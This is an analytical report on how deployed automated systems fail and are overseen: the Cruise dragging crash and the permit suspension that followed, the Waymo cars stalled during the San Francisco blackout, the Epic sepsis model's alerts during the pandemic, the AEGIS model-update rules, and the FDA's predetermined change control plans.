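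At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light in downtown San Francisco. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact.

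Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided this second collision. It also calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman places more of the responsibility on the car's design, because the software was tracking the woman and the Nissan on converging paths but did not account for a possible collision between them.

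The stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The software inferred the point of impact from where its lidar, a laser sensor, had last tracked an object. The lidar detected little of the woman except a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software rated a side collision as less severe and required the car to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled edge in its map led the software to reject the spot. The car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

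The failure to recognise her as a person made no difference at this stage, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle like a pedestrian. Cruise had been cautious about what the car might have hit, but the choice of manoeuvre also depended on where on the car the impact occurred.

A different safeguard ended the dragging. The woman's body was interfering with the wheels, and 5.8 seconds after impact the mismatch in wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, which stopped it three seconds later. Otherwise the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Cruise's remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

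### Why California suspended the permits

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 for two reasons. The car's behaviour raised concerns that Cruise's vehicles could not respond in a "safe and appropriate manner" to incidents involving a pedestrian. The DMV also found that Cruise had failed to tell it about the pullover when they met on October 3, which made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

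More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that meeting. Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, the full crash video for the DMV over a bad internet connection. They didn't point out the second movement and waited for questions. City officials saw the same video later that day without technical problems, had Cruise replay it as many as half a dozen times, and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath. The DMV learned of the movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise intended to mislead, but it did not interview the regulators.

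It is hard to say what the DMV would have done if Cruise had explained everything on the first day. The safety ground alone was enough for a suspension under the rule the DMV cited. Koopman thinks the communication failure, more than the crash, was arguably why Cruise had to shut down. The dates give some support to this, since Cruise showed the DMV the full video on October 13 and the suspension came 11 days later. But the DMV may have needed that time to investigate.

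The two grounds also called for different remedies. The DMV asked Cruise for a root cause analysis and proof that it had tested its changes, and separately asked why it had not shared complete data at the start. New software could fix only the safety problem. The DMV could not yet impose partial restrictions, so when it wanted a smaller Cruise fleet in August 2023, it had to get the company to halve the fleet voluntarily, as the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains.

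### The recall

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26, and in November it recalled all 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. If such collisions happen independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one over that distance is about 5% to 39%. One collision is not enough evidence to tell whether Cruise was unlucky or its estimate was too low.

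The remedy was an update to the software that detects collisions. Cruise said that with the update, the car would have stayed in place after the October 2 collision. It did not say publicly whether the new software could tell that someone was under the car or simply kept the car still after more kinds of collision. The second approach would be easier to get right, but it would leave more cars blocking lanes.

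Cruise installed the update in test cars with human supervisors and planned to install it in the driverless fleet before restarting service. The driverless service never resumed, and Cruise had ceased business operations by the time NHTSA closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025). The update may well have worked, but it was never used in a driverless service.

### The blackout of December 20, 2025

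Two years later, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns, but the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages.

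At first the cars kept moving. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that by evening the cars were sending more confirmation requests than the remote staff could handle, and some waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. That is about two stops per car, since Waymo told state regulators that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The reports of more than 1,500 stalled cars therefore seem to have counted stops as cars.

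The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) describes at least three cars that directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Cars also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Crews had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

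Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. The company says it paused as the outage continued and the city urged people to stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie, however, says in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that he heard Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. If that call prompted the pause, Waymo was relying on someone outside the company to notice that it should stop.

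### How a backlog builds

A small model helps to explain how a check that works in small outages can fail badly in a large one. Suppose $N$ cars are in the affected area, each moving car sends $a$ requests a minute, and the remote staff can answer $C$ requests a minute. A waiting car sends no new requests. If $aN$ is greater than $C$, the queue grows until the cars still moving send only as many requests as the staff can answer. The number of stopped cars, $L$, then satisfies

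$$a(N-L)=C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad L=N-\frac{C}{a}.$$

Take 800 cars and 20 remote workers who each need a minute per request. These figures are invented.

| Requests per moving car | Cars stopped at any time | Time each car is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 an hour | about 16 | about 1 minute |
| 1.8 an hour | 133 | 7 minutes |
| 6 an hour | 600 | 30 minutes |

From the first row to the second, requests per car rise by half and the number of stopped cars rises about eightfold. The model leaves out congestion caused by the stopped cars, which would make things worse.

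KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be enough on a normal day, when cars need help at different times and for different reasons, but in a blackout many cars need help at once.

After the blackout, Waymo gave its cars more information about outages so they would cross dark intersections more decisively. In the model, this lowers $a$. The company also revised its emergency procedures, set up a way to prioritise urgent problems and said it had improved staffing for major incidents. It would not tell the city how many remote workers it had added or how long its cars had blocked traffic.

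Cutting checks means relying more on the car's own judgement, and the blackout provided some evidence of how safe that is. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, without incident according to the company. By the rule of three, this would put the incident rate at no more than about 1 in 2,300 crossings. However, people confirmed some of those crossings, so these are not evidence of how safely the cars decide alone. Waymo has not published how many crossings people confirmed.

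### One car, a whole fleet, or a service

The harm from stopping one car depends mostly on where it stops and for how long. A car that stops for a minute on a quiet street causes almost no harm. But the day before San Francisco's hearing on the blackout, a single Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

When many cars stop together, they compete for the same remote staff, tow trucks and road space. Traffic can get around one stopped car, but two side by side can close a street. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so someone might need to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote staff and the software handle each car separately. Tests of single cars can miss the problem, because a car that waits briefly for advice at a dark traffic signal would seem to have behaved well.

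Ending a service is also different, because the cars have to keep driving for a while to get off the streets. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Ordering every car to stop where it was would have made the disruption during the blackout much worse.

The main harm from ending a service is the lost trips, along with any extra crashes if passengers switch to human-driven cars. That harm was probably small on the night of the blackout, when the city wanted people to stay at home. But public transport had also cut service, so anyone who had to travel had fewer options.

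### Would a better fallback solve the problem?

In the Cruise crash, the car did its worst avoidable harm by moving after it had stopped, so the crash does not show that the car should have carried on. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The crash is a reason to build a better fallback, such as Koopman's proposal that after a collision the car should wait briefly for remote help before it moves.

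Let $p$ be the chance that moving would injure someone, $H$ the harm if it does, and $B$ the harm from blocking the lane while the car waits for help. Moving at once is better than waiting only if $pH<B$. After a collision with an unidentified object, $p$ is not negligible and $H$ may be a death. If help connects within five seconds, as it did for Cruise, $B$ is tiny.

However, Cruise had designed the pullover as an improvement on stopping in the road. Before the crash, the City & County of San Francisco had complained in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) of unexpected stops lasting from minutes to hours. Koopman suggests that such criticism may have pushed Cruise towards clearing the lane quickly, though this is conjecture. A more sophisticated fallback also has more ways to fail. Cruise's pullover needed the correct location of the impact and a correct map, and had neither,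 whereas staying put would have needed less information.

At a dark traffic light, it may be better for a car to proceed slowly, treating the intersection as a four-way stop, than to wait for a person to help. Waiting for a person failed in the blackout, but it can still be the right response after a collision, as Koopman recommends. Collisions are rare and usually unrelated to each other, while one power cut can produce thousands of dark-signal crossings in an evening. A major earthquake could cause collisions and dark signals at the same time, and cars that had collided would then join the same queue for remote staff as cars at dark signals, unless the staff gave them priority.

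### What the rules require

California's 2026 rules require a manufacturer to describe how its cars are designed to reach a minimal risk condition, and how they come to a controlled stop if a failure prevents that. In their summary of the rules, California State Assembly staff mention no limit on how long a car may block a lane or how many cars may stop at once.

Since July 1, 2026, companies have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, using staff who know the vehicle's situation. This rule addresses the 53-minute hold but not the backlog, which consisted of requests from cars rather than calls from people. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineering professor Missy Cummings argues that regulators need to control how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. California now requires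 training for remote assistants and the ability to immobilise a car, but the Assembly's summary includes no minimum number of assistants per car.

Companies must also report immobilisations, including whether several of their cars were immobilised at once and whether one was blocking an emergency vehicle. A driverless car counts as immobilised if it stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits ten minutes for a remote assistant's advice and then drives on by itself does not seem to count. On that reading, if the blackout happened again, Waymo would have to report the 60 or so cars that crews retrieved, but not most of the 1,593 stops.

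## A hospital sepsis model in the pandemic: switching off, recalibrating or retraining

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts from a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The health-records company Epic had supplied the model to hundreds of US hospitals. Michigan's first COVID-19 patients had arrived three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting more alerts than they could handle.

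The Epic Sepsis Model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score was the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan sent an alert when the score reached 6.

### Why COVID-19 set off the alerts

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give two explanations for what they call spurious alerts. The pandemic changed who was in hospital (covariate shift) and changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis (concept drift). COVID-19 causes fever, fast breathing and organ damage, so the model could flag patients as septic when they had no bacterial infection.

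Singh, a co-author of that letter, also worked on *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), which counted the alerts. The researchers collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020 and aligned them by each system's first COVID-19 case. They applied Michigan's threshold of 6 to all four and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

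| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column comes from cancelled operations, which left fewer fairly healthy patients in hospital. But this would have raised the share only to 14%, even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert. The rest of the rise reflects 410 more alerts a day, or about 17 per hospital.

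Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were right. Some probably were, because the coronavirus can cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis caused by the virus in 28% of hospital stays with a positive coronavirus test at five Massachusetts hospitals. Early in the pandemic, a third of the patients with this kind of sepsis died. An accurate alert for such a patient might not have helped much, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacteria, and antibiotics do not treat a virus. So it isn't clear how much the model had stopped working, rather than correctly flagging patients whom staff already knew to be very sick.

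### What a hospital loses without the alerts

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a review that pooled 18 studies, found that mortality was 19% lower with alerts. If the alerts caused that difference, they would save between two and three people in every hundred in a group where 14% would otherwise die.

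Epic's model was probably worth less than that. Michigan's researchers tested it on patients from December 2018 to October 2019. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all patients. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were caught by the model but missed by clinicians. Epic replied that these were 183 patients who might otherwise have gone unnoticed. That would be about 17 a month if the alerts had run throughout the hospital, so switching off even a weak model can leave some patients without a timely warning.

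But false alerts take up staff time. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, so staff had to evaluate eight people to find one case. During a surge, each of those evaluations takes a nurse away from another patient. If staff start to ignore the alerts, the hospital also loses much of the benefit of the correct ones.

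Simple rules were not an obvious fallback, because the signs hospitals had long counted to screen for sepsis, such as fever and fast breathing, are also produced by COVID-19. That left the judgement of nurses and doctors, who could take the pandemic into account.

Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues say that the hospital paused it. Michigan later turned the original model's alerts back on, before it adopted Epic's second version in late 2024.

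### Moving the threshold and recalibrating

Michigan could have kept the model running with a higher alert threshold. This is a quick change, and it can be the right one when the scores have shifted but still rank patients sensibly. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models in healthcare* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening model that suddenly recalled three times as many women after a software update to the X-ray equipment. The model had not changed, and resetting its threshold for the new software could restore acceptable performance. At Michigan, however, the model already missed most sepsis cases at a threshold of 6 and would have missed more at a higher one.

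Recalibration changes the scores themselves. The usual method takes the risk $p$ that the model predicts and computes a corrected risk $p'$ from

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The intercept $a$ raises or lowers every prediction, and a slope $b$ below 1 pulls extreme predictions closer together. A hospital estimates both numbers from recent patients whose outcomes it knows.

Suppose a model has begun to exaggerate. These figures are invented.

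| Patients | Predicted risk | Actual sepsis rate | Risk after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The model predicts 260 cases, but there are 170. Setting the intercept $a=-1.10$ and the slope $b=0.5$ corrects the predictions for all three groups. For the top group, the predicted odds are 9 to 1. The slope changes the odds to their square root, 3 to 1, and the intercept divides them by 3, which gives even odds, or 50%.

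If the hospital sends an alert when the predicted risk reaches 50%, recalibration cuts the alerts from 300 to 100 and the sepsis cases among them from 100 to 50. The hospital would get the same alerts by raising the threshold on the old score to 90%. Recalibration is more useful when doctors read the risk itself, or when the hospital chose 50% because treatment becomes worthwhile at that risk.

Now suppose that 200 COVID-19 patients arrive, that the model gives them all a risk of 90%, and that 5% of them have bacterial sepsis. The top group now has 300 patients and 60 cases, a rate of 20%, which is below the middle group's 25%. Recalibration cannot fix this ranking, because any positive slope keeps the patients in the same order. A negative slope would reverse the whole order and put the 700 low-risk patients at the top.

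If staff can respond to 300 alerts, the recalibrated model issues those alerts for the top group and finds 60 cases. A model that also used COVID-19 test results could separate the 200 new patients from the 100 others. It could then issue 300 alerts for those 100 and the middle group, and find 100 cases.

Researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic's first model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan before the pandemic, and neither a new threshold nor recalibration would have changed that.

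### Refitting and replacing the model

Refitting a model on local data can change how it ranks patients by risk, because it changes the weight of each input. It also needs far more data than recalibration, which estimates only two numbers, and it needs confirmed outcomes. Epic's first model had fixed weights, so Michigan could not simply refit it. Even with full access to the model, the hospital would have had at most four weeks of data on COVID-19 patients when it stopped the alerts. It would also have had to decide whether to count sepsis caused by the virus as a case.

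A shift may also be temporary. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms for predicting perioperative mortality* reports that the surgical patient population changed abruptly in the first wave and had almost returned to the earlier pattern after the second. A model fitted to the first wave might have been out of date by the time anyone had tested it.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore match the response to the cause, suggesting recalibration when a disease becomes more or less common and retraining when treatments change. For an unexpected event such as a new disease, they list temporary deactivation and retraining, depending on what has gone wrong.

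The best evidence for retraining through the pandemic comes from a simulation with real hospital records. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict death within two weeks. The researchers trained a model on data from the years up to 2018 and ran it day by day through August 2020. A monitor compared each 14-day window with earlier data and started an update when it detected a shift. The updates significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

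Michigan's task would have been harder than the Toronto team's, because hospitals disagree about what counts as sepsis, while deaths are easy to record and the outcome is known within two weeks. The Toronto team could also compare many update schedules and amounts of past data, but a hospital in a new crisis would have to choose without knowing what was coming.

When change is slower, updating may bring only a modest gain. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness to temporal dataset shift in clinical medicine* tested a sepsis model from 2008–2010 on intensive care patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. A method that adapted to unlabelled recent data missed about as many cases as a model simply trained on data up to 2016.

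Epic released a second version in 2022 to replace its original model. The new version uses a large set of decision trees instead of a weighted sum, is trained on a newer definition of sepsis, and lets each hospital train it on its own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Epic had changed several things at once and all four systems had trained the model locally, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from local data.

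Local differences remained large even after this training. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Michigan's threshold, only 13% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The Michigan results also exclude 30% of sepsis cases because those patients became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against relying on the score.

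At Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues trained the second version on about 250,000 visits from 2023. They then ran it silently for almost six months in 2024, hiding its scores from clinicians so that its mistakes would not affect patients. A silent trial tests an update on the kind of patients it will be used for, but it takes time, and if the old model is off, the hospital has no alerts during the trial. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

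### AEGIS: separate decisions about the old and new models

A hospital or manufacturer that retrains a model regularly has to decide whether to release each new version and whether the version in use is still safe. In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) separate the two decisions and set fixed rules for each. They test the procedure on a sepsis model and a model that outlines brain tumours in scans.

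In each round, AEGIS adds a new batch of patients to the training data and trains a candidate model. It tests the candidate on a fixed benchmark (in the sepsis trial, 4,067 patients from one hospital). It also computes a drift score, the share of 34 monitored inputs whose distribution in the new batch differs significantly from the reference data. AEGIS then gives the candidate the first verdict in this table whose condition it meets.

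| Verdict | Condition in the sepsis trial |
|---|---|
| Reject | Catches less than 65% of sepsis cases |
| Clinical review | Catches less than 66%, or wrongly flags more than 40% of the others, or catches at least 1.5 percentage points fewer cases than the first approved model |
| Conditional approval | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70, or a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |

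The alarm goes off if the model already in use catches less than 65% of cases in the new batch, if it does clearly worse on that batch than on the benchmark, or if the drift score exceeds 0.90.

"Approve with alarm" means that the candidate has passed while the old model appears to be failing. In one round, Afdideh and colleagues severely distorted all 34 monitored inputs for a batch of 100 patients, and the old model failed on them. The candidate had trained on 20,994 patients, so the 100 had little influence on it, and it still did acceptably on the benchmark. They reason that the alarm strengthens the case for releasing the candidate.

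That reasoning has a gap, because the benchmark comes from the old conditions and none of the approval rules requires the candidate to do well on the new batch. In April 2020, a retrained model could have passed a test on patients from 2019 and then misfired on COVID-19 patients just as the old one did.

The approval also seems to conflict with the table. That candidate caught 69.7% of cases, 2.6 percentage points fewer than the first approved model, so it should have gone to clinical review. One round earlier, a candidate that caught 70.2% did go to review. The paper mentions a "gold-standard deferral", which apparently suspends this comparison while the alarm is on. Human review would be most valuable in an emergency, even though there may be a case for accepting a slightly weaker replacement then.

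"Reject with alarm" is more serious, because the old model is at risk and has no approved replacement. The researchers produced this result by adding 25,000 patients with noisy data and many false diagnoses. The candidate then detected only 42.8% of cases, and the old model failed on the same batch. Rolling back to another version from the old conditions may not help, so the remaining options are to restrict the model, switch it off or keep it running under close watch. AEGIS does not specify which to use. Michigan was in much the same position in 2020, with a doubtful model and no tested replacement.

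This result can also be a false alarm about the model. In the trial, some of the old model's errors were mismatches with diagnoses that the researchers had falsified. A real hospital with such errors in its data should correct them before judging either model.

In the brain-tumour trial, the patient group really did change. The benchmark contained scans taken after treatment, and the researchers later added scans from before surgery. The five candidate models then scored 0.90 or more out of 1 on the new scans, but their benchmark score fell from 0.742 to between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected them all. Rejecting them makes sense if the hospital will keep using the model on treated patients. If it will mostly use the model on patients before surgery, the benchmark measures performance on the wrong group.

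The first of the five rejected candidates also fell only slightly short, scoring 0.019 below the last approved model. The benchmark has 200 patients whose scores vary widely, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02. All five candidates would have passed with a tolerance of 0.019.

### How many patients it takes to detect a shift

Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift score on a real difference between two hospitals, one of which had supplied the reference data. They drew 100 batches of patients from each hospital at every batch size. With an alert set at a drift score of 0.30, they got these results.

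| Patients in the batch | AUC for telling the hospitals apart | Batches from the other hospital detected | Their average drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.82 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.15 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 11% | 0.27 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.54 |

There were no false alarms at any size. But with 100 batches, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three. The batches also reused the same patients, so they provide weaker evidence than 100 independent batches would.

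The drift score rises from 0.04 to 0.54 although the two hospitals stay the same, because larger batches let the statistical tests detect smaller differences. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a different amount of drift at each batch size. At 100 patients, the scores from the two hospitals barely overlapped, so a lower threshold would have detected the change with a fifth of the data.

The delay matters most in small units. Michigan recorded about 270 visits a day in the recent validation study, so it could collect data on 500 patients in two days. An intensive care unit that admits ten people a day would need 50 days, much longer than the three to four weeks that Michigan took to stop its alerts.

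The drift rules also leave a gap between 0.70 and 0.90, where a score is too high for conditional approval but too low for the alarm. Afdideh and colleagues describe this gap as a deliberate buffer, but under the sepsis trial's rules, a batch with 80% of its inputs shifted would be treated with less caution than one with 50% shifted.

The researchers call all their thresholds illustrative, and they designed the later sepsis rounds to produce particular verdicts. The trial therefore shows that the rules sort cases as intended, but not whether a hospital following them would make better decisions. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's entire intensive care stay, including how long it lasted, which no one could know when making a prediction.

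AEGIS has no direct test for concept drift. It computes its drift score from inputs alone, so the score cannot detect a change in what a fever indicates. Worse performance by the model in use could still trigger the alarm, but only after experts had confirmed which patients in the new batch had sepsis. Michigan's nurses noticed the problem without waiting for confirmed diagnoses, although they could not tell how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

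## Changes authorised in advance: the FDA's plan for medical AI

Under rules like those of AEGIS, a manufacturer could release a retrained model as soon as it passed its tests. But in the United States, a company that sells a medical device must generally make a new submission to the FDA and wait for a decision before releasing a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

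One result is that medical AI has tended to stay unchanged after authorisation. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, note that the FDA had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. A locked model may perform worse as patients, equipment or treatments change. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, report that approval takes more than a year for some AI devices, and that the data collected in the meantime go unused. Makers of other medical devices face a similar burden. By the end of 2024, manufacturers had filed 53,315 supplementary applications for the 1,678 devices approved through the FDA's strictest route, or about 32 per device.

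These reviews also stop bad changes. Feng and colleagues point out that companies have sometimes altered medical products to make comparison harder for competitors, to extend a patent or to sell a supposedly improved version. Well-meant retraining can also make a model worse.

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is meant to preserve FDA review without repeating it for every update. The manufacturer lists future changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews this plan together with the device. Under a law enacted in December 2022, the manufacturer can then make any change consistent with the authorised plan without a new submission.

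The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA issued a new edition on August 18, 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The new edition keeps the same three parts and also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance only makes recommendations, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

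### What a plan contains

The 2024 edition recommends that the description of modifications cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on more data of the same type, accept images from additional scanners, or improve performance for a group of patients within the population the device already serves. The description should also specify how often updates are expected and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own.

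The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will carry out each change:

- **Data:** how it will collect new data, establish the correct answers and keep test cases away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what starts the process, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the inputs.
- **Testing:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks. The new version should face both the original device and the last modified version.
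- **Release:** how the manufacturer will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the results.

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change individually, then considers how the changes interact and their combined effect. Two updates that are harmless separately could cause problems together, for example if one adds a new scanner and the other adjusts the alert threshold using images from the old scanner.

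The guidance covers devices that learn in operation, and the FDA is willing to consider plans in which software makes changes without human review. It regards these devices as more complex, suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on what the software may change, and recommends discussing such plans with the agency early. The FDA does not promise that any particular kind of self-updating device will be acceptable.

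### Changes outside the plan

The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices. All the changes in the right-hand column would need a new submission.

| Device | Change the plan allows | Change it does not allow |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin of the original | Claiming that the device predicts instability before it begins |
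| Skin lesion software for clinicians | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to find more of them, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

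In the intensive care example, the retrained model has gained a useful ability by accident, but the manufacturer never planned how to test it, so it cannot advertise the ability without a new submission. In the ventilator example, the change is on the list, but the manufacturer could not follow the protocol it had promised to use.

A plan can therefore deal with new conditions only if someone foresaw them. For example, if a sepsis model's plan allowed retraining when its inputs drifted, its manufacturer could perhaps have begun to retrain it on COVID-19 patients in April 2020, since they were still hospital patients at risk of sepsis. But counting sepsis caused by the virus as a case would have changed the reference standard. Judging by the ventilator example, that would have required a new submission during the emergency.

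A manufacturer that releases a significant change without following its plan generally puts the device in breach of the law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

If an update fails its tests, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and withholding the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Otherwise the old version stays in use, which is reasonable when the update was an optional improvement, but less so when the manufacturer was retraining because the old version had begun to fail. The hospital is then in the situation AEGIS labels "reject with alarm". The FDA asks manufacturers how they will respond to unexpected drops in performance and whether they have a plan for rollback, but it does not set a performance level at which they should withdraw the device.

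### Fibresolve: one planned change

Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. They have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases, and sometimes need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. In 2024, the FDA authorised version 1 together with a PCCP. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe the first update under that plan. Some of them work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

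Version 1 uses only a chest CT scan. The only planned change was to add a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). Version 2 combines the two models' outputs. If any of the additional information is missing, it falls back on version 1.

The researchers ran both versions on 300 patients from the study that had supported version 1, of whom 83 had the disease and 217 had something else. They also looked separately at 137 patients with thin-slice scans, the kind Fibresolve is meant for.

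| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, all patients | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Others correctly ruled out, all patients | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |
| Cases found, thin-slice scans | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Others correctly ruled out, thin-slice scans | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |

The plan required version 2 to be non-inferior to version 1 with a margin of 10 percentage points, meaning that the whole confidence interval for the difference had to lie above −10. Version 2 passed easily on both sensitivity and specificity. Its sensitivity, the share of cases found, was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +9.1. Its specificity, the share of other patients correctly ruled out, was 1.4 points higher, with an interval from −0.5 to +3.7.

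There is only weak evidence that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, and from the counts in the paper's table, version 2 must have been right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the disagreements, but the test appears to compare only the total number of patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both. Among patients whose lung capacity was still normal, both versions found only 11.8% of cases, so the additional information did not help with the mild disease that is hardest to see.

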